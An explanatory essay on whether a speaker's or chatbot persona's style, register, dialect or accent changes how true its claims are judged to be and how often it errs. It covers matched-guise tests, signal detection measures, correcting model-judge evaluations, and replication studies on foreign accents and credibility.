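# Does a persona's speaking style change how truthful its claims are judged to be?

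## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A speaker's choice of words and pronunciation affects what listeners think of the speaker. Researchers study whether it also affects how true listeners judge the speaker's claims to be. Chatbots raise a second question, which is whether the claims themselves change, because a chatbot will change its speaking style on request and may state different facts when it does.

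The claim that leafcutter ants grow fungus for food can be made in different styles. A formal speaker might say, "Leafcutter ants cultivate fungus as their source of food." In slang it could be "Leafcutter ants grow their own fungus to chow down on, no joke," and in a non-standard dialect of English, "Them leafcutter ants grows fungus for their food." A warm speaker might say "What a lovely question!" before making the claim. The speaker seems more educated in one version and friendlier in another, and each version suits a different occasion. The claim is equally true in every version and can be checked against the same source.

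Does a persona's voice change judged accuracy, meaning how true or correct a person or a model takes a claim to be? And does asking a language model to use that voice change its error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong when checked against known answers? Either can change without the other. A slangy chatbot might be as accurate as a formal one while its users trust it less, and a warm one might make more mistakes without anybody noticing.

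Whether a persona changes a chatbot's error rate is an open question, because the chatbot composes a new answer in each voice instead of rewording a finished one. On a help page about ChatGPT's selectable personalities, OpenAI prints seven answers to the question "Do ants farm fungi?" All seven say yes, but their details differ. The "Efficient" answer names the group of ants and describes their method in a few plain sentences. The "Quirky" one adds that ants were already running mushroom ranches while dinosaurs were still around. *The coevolution of fungus-ant agriculture* (2024), which used evolutionary trees of 475 fungi and 276 ants, dates the origin of the practice to about 66 million years ago, when an asteroid impact ended the Cretaceous period and wiped out the dinosaurs other than birds. The Quirky answer's added claim is therefore doubtful at best, and the Efficient answer doesn't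 include it. One example can't establish an error rate, but it illustrates how a voice could raise one, by adding details that may be wrong. OpenAI says that a personality does not change what ChatGPT can or cannot do.

### Persona, register, dialect and accent

A persona is the character or manner that a speaker or language model adopts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes it as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. The paper points out that a person may write formally at work and casually to friends while keeping the same persona. That person is changing register, which is the level and kind of language suited to a situation.

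In *Standard English*, the sociolinguist Peter Trudgill separates two things that the wider sense of "register" covers. He uses "style" for the scale from formal to informal, and "register" only for the vocabulary of a subject such as law or medicine. To illustrate the formality scale, he describes a tired father as "exceedingly fatigued subsequent to his extensive peregrination" at the formal end and "bloody knackered after his long trip" at the informal end. The two sentences mean more or less the same thing, and Trudgill considers both Standard English, including the one with swearing.

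A dialect is a variety of a language tied to a region or social group, with its own grammar, vocabulary and sounds. The standard variety is the one that schools teach and institutions use. Trudgill treats it as one more dialect, but an unusual one, because he estimates that only about 12 to 15 percent of people in Britain speak it natively, most of them near the top of the social scale. Dialect and register vary independently. "Father were very tired after his lengthy journey" is fairly formal but non-standard, and "There was two eskers what we saw in them U-shaped valleys" combines the technical terms of physical geography with non-standard grammar. Trudgill also notes that philosophy professors in Bern may discuss Kant in the local Swiss German. An experimenter who compares formal standard English with casual non-standard English therefore changes both dialect and formality, and cannot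 tell which one affected the ratings.

Roessel, Schoel and colleagues (2019), in *Shedding New Light on the Evaluation of Accented Speakers*, define accent as only a manner of pronunciation, so a person can speak standard English with a strong accent. A writer can at most hint at an accent with odd spelling, whereas persona, register, the standard variety and a dialect's grammar and vocabulary all survive in writing. Researchers can therefore study dialect with text alone, but experiments on accents need recordings, and their results apply only by analogy to a chatbot that types.

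### The matched-guise test

The matched-guise test is the standard tool for isolating the effect of a voice. People judge the same content in different voices, so differences in their ratings come from the voice. Wallace Lambert, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, introduced the test in 1960 with Hodgson, Gardner and Fillenbaum to find out what the city's residents thought of English and French.

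Soukup, in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, quotes the experimenters' procedure. Four bilingual men each recorded a two-and-a-half-minute passage of philosophical French prose and a fluent English version of it. Two more men recorded one version each as filler. Listeners heard the ten recordings in alternating French and English, with each bilingual man's two recordings as far apart as possible, and were told only that they would hear ten male voices. They rated each voice on traits such as height, good looks, leadership, intelligence, dependability and kindness, using 14 scales by Cargile's count in *Language Attitudes*. On average, the four bilingual men scored higher on several traits, including kindness and intelligence, when they spoke English. Because the same men spoke both languages, the difference had to come from the language and what the listeners associated with it.

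The design sacrifices some realism, because few people naturally read philosophy aloud to strangers in two languages. Some researchers prefer a "verbal guise", with a different, natural speaker for each variety, and accept that the speakers will also differ in pitch and tone. Lambert's group gave no direct evidence that listeners failed to recognise the repeated voices, and Soukup doubts that whether they did matters. While trying out a study in Oman, she played recordings to the nephew of one of her speakers. He recognised his aunt at once in both languages, but still rated her as much less educated, though a little more likeable, when she spoke Baluchi instead of Arabic. This is an anecdote about one listener, but it is relevant to chatbots, because users often know that the same system is answering in another voice, having chosen the setting themselves.

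The method also works with written text and with language models in place of human listeners. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) gave five language models texts in African American English and Standard American English and measured which traits the models associated with each. The paired texts had the same meaning in one setting and different meanings in the other, to reflect how topics differ between dialects in real life. A newer version, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), has models rate tweets with equivalent intent on a graded scale, sometimes one at a time and sometimes in pairs, and includes a condition where the prompt names the dialect.

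All of these experiments measure impressions of a speaker or writer, and none of Lambert's scales measured whether listeners thought the passage was true. Someone may think a man unintelligent and still believe him about the time of the next train. To test truth judgments, a researcher has to ask about the statement rather than the person, and replace the philosophical passage with short factual statements, some true and some false. The listeners should have no firm view on these statements, because the voice can't influence their judgment if they already know the answer. Each listener should also hear a given statement in only one voice, since a person who hears the ant claim twice will probably repeat their first judgment.

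Changing a persona's style without changing its content is difficult, especially for warmth. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains how users can turn warmth up or down and "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe". Its two sample answers give tips for a job interview, but the tips differ. The warm answer covers strong stories, practice out loud and curiosity about the team. The cooler one also covers practice, but it includes researching the company and checking the logistics, which the warm one leaves out. A reader who found the cooler answer more accurate or complete might be responding to the advice rather than the style.

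### How a language model gets a voice

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, a stage called pre-training. Predicting a forum argument or a novel well requires some model of the people in it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) write that the language model therefore learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant" that users meet. They are unsure how complete this account is.

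The easiest way to change that character is to add an instruction to the prompt. Developers usually put it in the system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation, and OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* recommends setting tone and level of detail there. An assigned role covers more than tone. The template in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) begins "You are embodying the role of" and includes an instruction to give answers that reflect the character's experiences, beliefs and vocabulary. Because the role includes beliefs, a model that plays a medieval physician and explains fever by an excess of blood has followed its instructions but given a wrong answer.

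Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples, changes the model's parameters and so affects every later conversation. According to *AI YOU Town* (2026), prompting needs no training and carries over easily from one model to another, but models drift out of character in long conversations, while fine-tuning holds the character better but takes more computing and risks weakening the model's general abilities.

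Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared several ways of getting a model to play 15 historical characters, including Darwin: system prompts, up to 32 first-person questions and answers in the context, fine-tuning on 300 in-character examples, and a longer "character training" that starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. They then tested statements that the character would have believed but that are false today, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light. To see whether the model's internal state changed along with its words, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score of the character's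 false beliefs by only 0.05 in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, while character training raised it by 0.124. Behaviour shifted far more. When challenged, the model stood by the false belief 14% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 62% after character training.

Sturgeon and colleagues concede that the probe may track something close to truth, such as how plausible a sentence is as text. Even if the probe does track truth, a steady reading does little to help the user, who sees only the model's answers. The error rate is based on those answers.

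These roles come with outdated beliefs, so their errors are expected. Marks and colleagues discuss a more surprising case, in which training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states, a figure last correct in 1889. They suggest that a speaker who uses such names probably lives in the nineteenth century, and that the training made the Assistant more like that speaker. If they are right, training a model to speak in a certain style can unintentionally change its factual claims.

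Whichever method researchers use, they have to check that it worked, because a request for a persona is distinct from the behaviour it produces, as *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) makes explicit. They often leave the check to a model judge, a language model that grades or compares answers. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which covered 275 roles from editor to jester, a small OpenAI model sorted the answers into full, partial or no role-playing. Other studies use model judges to grade quality or correctness, and these judges, like Lambert's listeners, may rate the same content higher or lower because of the voice.

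### Style as evidence and style as bias

Such a response is not always a mistake. Trudgill suspects that using "clavicle" instead of "collar-bone" does little except mark the speaker as a doctor, but that is useful to know when you want advice about a shoulder. Suppose, with invented figures, that strangers who say "clavicle" are right in 90% of their claims about bones and strangers who say "collar-bone" are right in 70%. A listener who knows nothing else about the two speakers and trusts the first more by about 20 percentage points has used the evidence well. If the listener instead gives the first a 95% chance of being right and the second 40%, the gap is 55 points, of which 20 are justified and 35 are bias. If both speakers then show a medical licence, the word adds little evidence, and a listener who still trusts the first more by 20 points is also biased.

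Hedges, phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", work the same way. A careful speaker hedges when less sure, so a listener is right to be less confident in the claim.

Roessel and colleagues found a response to style that is much harder to defend. In their first experiment, 137 students at a German university heard a candidate for a teaching post present herself in English with a native, slightly accented or strongly accented pronunciation. The students knew she would teach in German, so her English did not matter for the job. The experimenters also varied how good her arguments for her qualification were. The students rated the candidate as less hireable when her accent was strong, and the quality of her arguments then no longer affected their ratings, although it was better evidence than her accent. A strong accent can also hurt a speaker by lowering processing fluency, which is how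 easy a message is to take in. However, the students rated her suitability for a job and did not judge the truth of what she said.

In a matched-guise test, the experimenter decides which statements are heard in which voice, so within the experiment the voice gives no information about whether a statement is true. Listeners do not know this, and they bring habits from ordinary life, where the voice may give some. A difference in their ratings shows that they used the voice, but whether they were wrong to do so depends on how strongly voice and knowledge are correlated outside the laboratory.

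For a language model, the usual link between how a speaker sounds and how accurate they are may be missing. A doctor says "clavicle" after years of training, but a model says it because a prompt asked for a doctor's voice. Without that prompt, the same model with the same parameters would have said "collar-bone". Users who trust the doctor's voice more are making a mistake if the prompt leaves the model's error rate unchanged, but they may be partly right if it changes the error rate. To determine how much of a reaction to a chatbot's voice is bias, researchers must first measure how often the chatbot is wrong in that voice.

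## Separating judged truth from actual truth in one experiment

Suppose people judge 78% of a chatbot's claims to be true when it writes formally and 72% when it writes casually. They may distrust casual writing, or the chatbot may make more mistakes when it writes that way, or both. We can't tell which from the two percentages alone, because each depends on three quantities.

Let a be the share of the chatbot's claims that are correct, so that its error rate is 1 − a. Let h be the chance that a rater judges a correct claim true, and f the chance that a rater judges a false claim true. The share of all claims that raters judge true, J, is then

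J = a·h + (1 − a)·f

The first term covers the correct claims that raters accept, and the second covers the false claims they accept. A bias in judgment changes h or f, while a change in the error rate changes a. Medical statisticians have long used the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges and calls it the "classical misclassification relationship".

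### Three invented cases

In the first invented case, a chatbot with a formal voice gets 80% of its claims right. Raters accept 95% of the correct claims and 10% of the false ones, so J = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78.

In a casual voice the chatbot is just as accurate, but raters accept only 88% of its correct claims, so J falls to 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.724. Raters now wrongly reject 9.6% of everything it tells them, up from 4%. Anyone who took the ratings as a measure of accuracy would mistakenly report a loss of 5.6 percentage points.

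The chatbot gets only 72% of its claims right in a warm voice. Raters still accept 95% of the correct claims, but they also accept 35% of the false ones, so J = 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.35 = 0.782. The ratings match those for the formal voice, although accuracy is 8 points lower. The lower accuracy alone would have reduced J by 6.8 points, but raters believed more of the false claims, which raised it by 7. Users are much worse off despite the similar ratings, because the share of claims that are false and believed rises from 2% to 9.8%.

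### Sensitivity and bias

Raters might reject more correct claims in a casual voice because they have become more sceptical of everything in that voice, or because the voice makes true and false claims harder to tell apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studies of perception, separates these explanations. It assumes that each claim seems true to some degree, that correct claims seem truer on average than false ones, and that a rater answers "true" whenever the impression is strong enough. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average correct claim and the average false one, in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is how far the rater's threshold lies from the midpoint between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

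d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means raters cannot tell true from false. A negative c means they lean towards answering "true", and a positive c means they lean towards "false". The results for the invented cases are as follows.

| Voice | a | h | f | J | d′ | c |
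|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.780 | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| Casual | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.724 | 2.46 | +0.05 |
| Warm | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.782 | 2.03 | −0.63 |

The warm voice makes raters worse at telling true claims from false ones and more inclined to answer "true". The casual voice also makes them worse at telling the two apart, but less inclined to answer "true", because they reject more correct claims without catching any more false ones. If they had only become more sceptical, f would have fallen along with h. For example, with h at 0.90 and f at 0.05, d′ would stay at 2.93 and c would rise to +0.18.

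Real judgments can shift in this second way. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined 67 articles in which 194,438 people rated the accuracy of news. People were more sceptical of news that went against their politics, but there was no evidence that they became better or worse at telling true news from false. If a disliked accent works like a disliked political slant, it should change c but not d′.

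The sign of c depends on what the researcher counts as a signal. *Misinformation effects in an online sample* uses the convention above. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, count a lie as the signal, so a positive c in their results means that judges tended to answer "truth".

The formulas also assume that impressions of correct and false claims follow normal curves with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers can test this assumption with confidence ratings but not with plain true-or-false answers. If the assumption fails, a change in bias alone can alter d′. The formulas also break down when a rater accepts every correct claim or no false ones, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of claims before calculating each rate. The same two measures suit a model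 judge as well as a human rater, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses them for language models that must decide when to act.

### Measuring how a voice affects judgment

A researcher can estimate h and f for each voice by running a matched-guise test with statements of known truth. Half might be true, such as "Leafcutter ants grow fungus for food," and half false, such as "Leafcutter ants grow moss for food." The proportion of true statements should be the same in every voice, since raters who repeatedly encounter false statements in one voice may learn to doubt that voice.

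Someone then has to rewrite each statement in each voice, and the rewriting can change the claim. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite test passages in the voices of 1,200 personas to see whether other models would do worse on questions about the passages. They told the rewriting models to keep the key information, add nothing and refuse if they couldn't do the job. They also had the models rewrite the passages in plain Standard American English, to separate the effect of a voice from the effect of rewriting, and used a model to check that each new passage still contained the answers to the questions.

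These precautions are sensible but too weak for a study of judged truth. In one passage, a neighbour's daughter bought the house next door "last October", which the rewrite changed to "a while back". "Shanghai" became "China", and chicken disappeared from a list of foods. The check could not catch these changes because it covered only the facts that the questions asked about. A vaguer date makes a claim harder to get wrong and may turn a false statement into a true one. Truong and colleagues also found more hedges in the prompts of the personas on which models did worst. If a casual rewrite adds "I think", raters who trust it less may be responding to the stated doubt rather than to the casual style.

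A stricter check requires the rewrite to follow from the original and the original from the rewrite, with every name, number and hedge intact. Two people should make this comparison independently, because automatic checkers disagree, and the two models that Truong and colleagues used gave the same verdict in only about 85% of cases. When a statement fails the check in one voice, the researcher should drop it from all of them. Otherwise the voices would have different sets of statements, and a voice that is hard to write in might be left with only the statements that are easy to rewrite.

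Each voice also needs several speakers, or several writers if the experiment uses text. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates the problem with a brain region that responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". These six words are weak evidence that the region responds more to nouns than to verbs in general. Likewise, an experiment with one formal speaker and one casual speaker is weak evidence about the two voices, because it compares only two people. Zloteanu and Vuorre describe a "demeanor bias", in which some people come across as honest or dishonest whatever they say. If the only casual speaker is one of them, adding raters will only measure the effect of his manner more precisely. Having each speaker record every voice, as Lambert's bilingual men did, removes most of this problem, but one man's casual voice may still be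 unusual.

With three voices, the researcher can divide the raters into three groups and have each group hear a given statement in a different voice. Each rater then hears every voice but hears each statement only once. But raters who hear all the voices may guess the purpose of the study. They might then give the answers they think the researcher wants, or take care not to seem prejudiced against a dialect.

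The evidence is mixed on how much people change their answers when they know a study's hypothesis. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that manipulated what participants were told about the expected outcome. On average, responses moved towards the hypothesis by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the effect varied widely. By contrast, *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) revealed the hypothesis to some of its 2,254 participants and found no change in how they shared money, judged a moral dilemma or felt about a group. None of those tasks involved judging facts, and a rater who hears a strong dialect may have a more personal reason to adjust an answer. A simple precaution is to give some additional raters only one voice each. If the difference between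 voices is the same for them, it is unlikely to be caused by raters guessing the hypothesis.

The analysis should use every single judgment instead of an average for each rater. Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences among raters and among the items they judge. Adapted to this experiment, its core is

z(P) = −c + d′·T + β·V + γ·T·V

where P is the chance that a rater answers "true". T is +½ for a true statement and −½ for a false one, and V is 0 for the formal voice and 1 for the casual one. A negative β means that the casual voice makes raters more sceptical, and a negative γ means that it makes them worse at telling true from false. In the invented casual case, β would be about −0.23 and γ about −0.47.

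The model also includes random effects, which let raters differ in sensitivity and bias, and let some statements and speakers seem more believable than others. It should let the effect of the voice vary in the same way. Without these terms, the analysis treats repeated judgments of one statement as independent, and its results look more certain than they are. Zloteanu and Vuorre demonstrate the method on simulated data, modelled on a real experiment, in which 106 people each judge 40 videos. Even with 4,240 judgments, the 95% interval for d′ runs from −0.35 to 0.38. A study of voices therefore needs many statements as well as many raters.

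### Measuring how often the chatbot is wrong

The experiment so far gives no estimate of a, because the researcher decided how many statements would be false. To measure a, the researcher has to let the chatbot write its own answers. The chatbot should get the same questions several times in every voice, and all of the questions should have known answers. If the answers in two voices were independent, the study would need about 440 questions per voice to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 72% correct. Using the same questions for both voices usually reduces that number.

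The result depends on whether the researcher counts errors per claim or per answer. A chatty voice tends to add claims, as ChatGPT's "Quirky" answer about ants did. If 96% of claims are correct in both a terse voice and a chatty one, and errors are independent, a terse answer with two claims contains an error about 8% of the time and a chatty answer with five claims about 18% of the time. Both the per-claim and per-answer rates are worth reporting, since users of the terse voice see fewer answers with errors even though its claims are no more accurate.

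Raters should also judge a sample of these free answers, so that the researcher can compare the share they accept with the share the formula predicts from a, h and f. The two shares are likely to differ, because a chatbot's own mistakes may be more plausible than falsehoods a researcher made up. Raters would then accept more of the chatbot's mistakes, and the f from the fixed statements would be too low.

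Deciding which answers are correct is difficult. Suppose the answer key is "fungus" and the chatbot replies, "They grow fungus, believe it or not!" A program that requires an exact match marks this as wrong. A common alternative, the F1 score, balances the share of the key's words that appear in the answer against the share of the answer's words that appear in the key. It gives the chatty reply 0.25 and a bare "fungus" 1. Either method would make a chatty voice look inaccurate. Truong and colleagues scored reading-comprehension answers partly by the share of the key's words they contained, which does not penalise extra words. However, that method would also give full marks to a wrong answer such as "Not fungus, they grow moss."

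Researchers therefore often ask a model judge to read the answers. If the voice sways the judge, the judge's h and f differ between voices, and the accuracy it reports is another J, with the same problem the judge was supposed to solve.

If h and f are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true accuracy:

a = (J − f) / (h − f)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate h and f from a set of answers that people have also graded. They show that the correction still works when the proportion of right answers in the graded set differs from that in the test. But this holds only if the judge reacts only to whether an answer is correct, which may not be true when the voice changes.

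Suppose a model judge has the same h and f as the raters in the invented cases, and the researcher measures them only for formal answers. Applying the correction to the warm voice gives an accuracy of (0.782 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 80.2%, so the true 8-point loss does not appear. Applying it to the casual voice gives 73.4%, which increases the apparent loss from 5.6 points to 6.6, although the true loss is zero.

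Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger distortion in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a standard benchmark, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. A third model, Mistral Large, graded the answers. Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with a shared h and f put Gemma 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (h − f = 0.09) than for Qwen (h − f = 0.38). On mathematics questions the two models were almost tied, yet the same judge's raw grades put Gemma 4.6 points behind. These results show that a judge can produce a gap as large as many plausible effects of style, even between models that are almost equally accurate. They do not measure the effect of style itself, because Fiedler compared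 two models and did not trace the difference to style.

The remedy is to have people grade a sample of answers in every voice and to estimate h and f separately for each, which takes a lot of work. In one example from Lee and colleagues, where the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a 95% interval 10 points wide requires about 200 human-graded answers. The difference between two such estimates is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so an 8-point loss would be barely detectable. Even with separate estimates, results can be unreliable if the judge is poor. When Fiedler applied the same correction with separate values to the biology answers, the interval for the gap ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Another method that used human grades for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, roughly three times its true lead. Fiedler advises researchers to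 publish h and f for each condition, with their uncertainty, and to make weaker claims when h − f is small or differs between conditions.

Researchers can also hide the persona's voice from the grader, human or model, by restating each answer in neutral wording that keeps every claim and hedge. The grader then compares the restatement with the answer key. The restatement needs the same two-way check as the rewritten statements, because a model that tidies up a rambling answer may also correct the answer's mistakes.

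## Foreign accents and belief in trivia statements

Since 2010, psychologists have run experiments similar to the one above, using foreign accents. Listeners hear trivia statements, such as "Ants don't sleep", and rate how likely each one is to be true. In the earliest study, listeners believed speakers with a foreign accent slightly less. Several later studies found no such difference, and two studies that used the same recordings got different results.

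### Why an easy message can seem truer

These experiments are based on the idea that people treat how easily they take in a message as evidence about the message. In a talk on her research, the psychologist Shiri Lev-Ari introduced this idea with a demonstration from Tversky and Kahneman. More English words have K as their third letter than begin with K, but most people think the opposite because words that begin with K come to mind more easily.

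Processing fluency may affect belief in a similar way. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, suggest that people learn from experience to associate ease of processing with truth. True statements get repeated more often than false ones, and repetition makes a statement easier to process, so ease is a reasonable clue to truth. When researchers expose people to statements where the easy ones tend to be false, people start to believe easy statements less.

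Ease of processing is a misleading clue to truth when it has some other source. In 1999 Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. *Processing of veracity cues* describes some statements as black on white and others as yellow on white. Readers judged the yellow statements true at about chance level and the black ones true more often, whether or not they were true. In signal detection terms, legible print changed readers' bias but not their sensitivity.

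McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) took little-known rhyming sayings, such as "Woes unite foes", and replaced one word with a synonym to remove the rhyme ("Woes unite enemies"). People thought the rhyming versions described the world more accurately, although the meaning was the same. The usual explanation is that rhyme makes a sentence easier to process, but Lev-Ari considers the result less direct evidence than the colour experiment. Rhyme might work in other ways. For example, it makes a sentence sound like a proverb, and people may assume that a proverb has stood the test of time.

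Foreign-accented speech takes extra effort to process even when the listener understands it accurately, according to earlier work that *Listening Effort Across Non-Native and Regional Accents* (2025) builds on. If listeners mistake that effort for a sign that a claim is doubtful, even those with no prejudice will believe speakers with foreign accents somewhat less.

### Lev-Ari and Keysar's two experiments

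Lev-Ari and Keysar recruited 30 native speakers of American English for their first experiment and excluded two who guessed its purpose. Nine speakers had each recorded the same 45 trivia statements, about half of them true. Three were native English speakers, three had a mild accent (Polish, Turkish or Austrian German), and three had a heavy accent (Korean, Turkish or Italian). Four native speakers had sorted the accents by how hard each speaker was to understand.

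Each listener heard every statement once, 15 in each kind of accent, and the experimenters varied which speakers read which statements. They added some statements read by two more native speakers to make the accents less conspicuous. After each statement, the listener marked a point on a 14 cm line that ran from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and the experimenters measured how far the mark was from the false end.

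The average rating was 7.59 cm for native speakers, 6.95 cm for mild accents and 6.84 cm for heavy ones. Both kinds of accent differed significantly from native speech, but not from each other. The gaps of 0.64 and 0.75 cm are about 5% of the line's length. Both accented averages were close to the line's midpoint of 7 cm, just as the yellow statements were close to chance, so the result could as easily come from easy speech raising belief as from difficult speech lowering it.

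Listeners said they already knew the answer for 6.1% of the statements. Lev-Ari and Keysar found no sign that the accent mattered less for these, and concluded that knowledge doesn't protect people from the effect. But 6.1% is only about 77 judgments across three kinds of accent, too few to support a conclusion either way.

In the second experiment, 27 new listeners heard the same recordings, grouped by speaker. The experimenters told them the study was about whether people are less likely to believe speech that is hard to understand, and asked them to rate how hard each speaker was to understand. Mildly accented speech was no longer rated less truthful than native speech (the averages were 7.52 and 7.47), but heavily accented speech still averaged only 6.9. Lev-Ari and Keysar infer that listeners tried to correct for the difficulty but succeeded only when the accent was mild. Some listeners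 may instead have gone along with the hypothesis once they knew it, and heavy accents were their clearest opportunity to do so.

Belief also fell as rated difficulty rose, which is the paper's most direct evidence for the fluency explanation. However, listeners rated difficulty just after judging the same speaker's statements, and with the hypothesis in mind.

Both experiments averaged the ratings of true and false statements together, so they can show bias, meaning a general shift in belief, but not whether an accent makes true and false claims harder to tell apart. With about half the statements false, a listener who believes everything a little less is not worse informed overall. The speaker is at a disadvantage, though, because listeners believe them less than they would believe a native speaker who said the same thing.

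### Whether the messenger design excludes prejudice

A listener who thinks that foreigners know less, or lie more, would also give lower ratings to accented speech, even if it was easy to follow. Lev-Ari and Keysar tried to rule this out by telling listeners that the speakers were only reading out text supplied by the experimenter. To reinforce this, they first had each listener record five statements, supposedly for future participants, and revealed only afterwards which were true. Someone who has just read out a claim about camels without knowing whether it is true should see that a Korean reader's knowledge doesn't matter either.

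This deals well with reasoned prejudice, in which the listener infers what the speaker knows. It may not deal with automatic reactions, because a person can accept that the speaker's origins are irrelevant and still feel less inclined to agree. Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, point out that listeners classify a speaker as a foreigner without trying to, and that hearing native and foreign voices in the same session, as the listeners did in 2010, may encourage them to compare the two groups.

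Lev-Ari and Keysar offer two replies to the objection that prejudice explains their results. Their listeners could not identify the speakers' native languages, so they can't have been applying stereotypes of particular nations. The results also changed when the experimenters warned listeners about the difficulty of understanding accented speech, which suggests that difficulty was the cause. Neither reply rules out prejudice. People can feel a vague unease about foreigners without knowing which country they come from, and a warning about unfair judgments may lead people to restrain a prejudice as well as to correct for the effort of listening.

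A third reason to disbelieve a messenger is that she may have got the message wrong. Avarino, Thorburn and White (2021) tested this in *Broken Telephone* with 64 six-year-olds in Canada. In the story, a girl called Emily telephones two friends, but the children in the study hear only noise on the line. The friends then report what she said, one in a local accent and the other in a Chinese accent, and their reports differ in one invented word. For example, one says that a big bird is called a "toma" and the other says "modi". The children picked the local speaker's version as true 63% of the time. They also tended to say that they had understood her better, and that she had understood Emily better. Both answers predicted which version they believed, the first more strongly. They showed no significant preference when asked which girl they liked.

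The children's answers fit the fluency account, but they also show that a messenger's competence can matter even when her own knowledge is irrelevant. Adults in the 2010 study had less reason to doubt the speakers' competence because the speakers were reading from a text, though some may still have wondered whether a speaker with a heavy accent had misread a word.

### Attempts to repeat the result

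In *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, Souza and Markman (2013) tried to extend the finding but could not reproduce it. At the University of Texas at Austin, 65 students heard 48 statements and rated them from 1 to 10. A third of the statements came from a native speaker, a third from speakers of Brazilian Portuguese and a third from speakers of Korean. A separate group had confirmed that the foreign speakers sounded foreign. Accent did not significantly affect the ratings (p = 0.83).

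Souza and Markman also made native speech harder to follow by adding white noise for 26 listeners, a babble of voices for 12, and louder babble for another 13. None of it affected belief. This is weaker evidence against the fluency account than it looks, because the account predicts disbelief only when people mistake the source of the difficulty, and anyone who hears a loud hiss knows why listening is hard. But a heavy accent is an obvious source of difficulty too, and Lev-Ari and Keysar found that it lowered belief even after a warning. Defenders of the account would need to explain why listeners can discount noise but not a heavy accent.

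In a further study, 60 students estimated the prices of products after hearing spoken reviews. Other raters found the foreign reviewers much harder to understand than the native ones (3.5 versus 1.05 on a 7-point difficulty scale). The students gave higher estimates after positive reviews than after negative ones, so they were paying attention, but the accent had no effect. Estimating a price is different from rating whether a statement is true, but students who doubted the foreign reviewers should have given their opinions less weight.

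Souza and Markman suggest that the 2010 finding was a false positive, an effect that appeared by chance. Chance alone does not explain the result very well, because the effect of accent was significant at the 1% level in both 2010 experiments. However, both experiments used the same nine speakers, so any peculiarity of those voices would have affected both results. A footnote in the 2010 paper mentions another group of listeners, who had different instructions and whose results the paper does not report.

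Stocker ran a larger version online in Switzerland, with 194 French-speaking and 183 Swiss-German-speaking listeners. They judged 48 statements in their own language from speakers with French, Swiss-German, Italian and English accents. Accent again had no effect on belief, even though the listeners held stereotypes about accents. Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl (2017) report in *Credibility of native and non-native speakers of English revisited* that when Stocker asked the listeners to match adjectives to accents, each group gave most of the credibility-related adjectives to its own accent. Wetzel, Zufferey and Gygax (2021), in *Do non-native and unfamiliar accents sound less credible?*, tested familiar and unfamiliar accents in French and also found that a foreign accent did not reduce belief. Their paper appeared in a journal devoted to null results. Most journals prefer positive findings, so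 other failures to find an effect may have gone unpublished.

Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl themselves found a puzzling difference. They tested 121 students in Prague and Łódź, all non-native speakers of English and 82 of them Czech. The students rated 60 statements on a 7-point scale, and the analysis excluded any they already knew or had not understood. Of the 12 speakers who read the statements, six were native English speakers (three British and three American), three were Czech, and the other three were native speakers of French, Egyptian Arabic and Russian. As in 2010, the experimenters explained that the speakers were only reading from a list.

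The students believed the native speakers more, and the difference was highly significant. The evidence became much weaker when Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl separated the four groups of speakers and accounted for differences in how individual listeners responded to each group. The students still believed British speakers more than both foreign groups, but their ratings of American and Czech speakers did not differ significantly.

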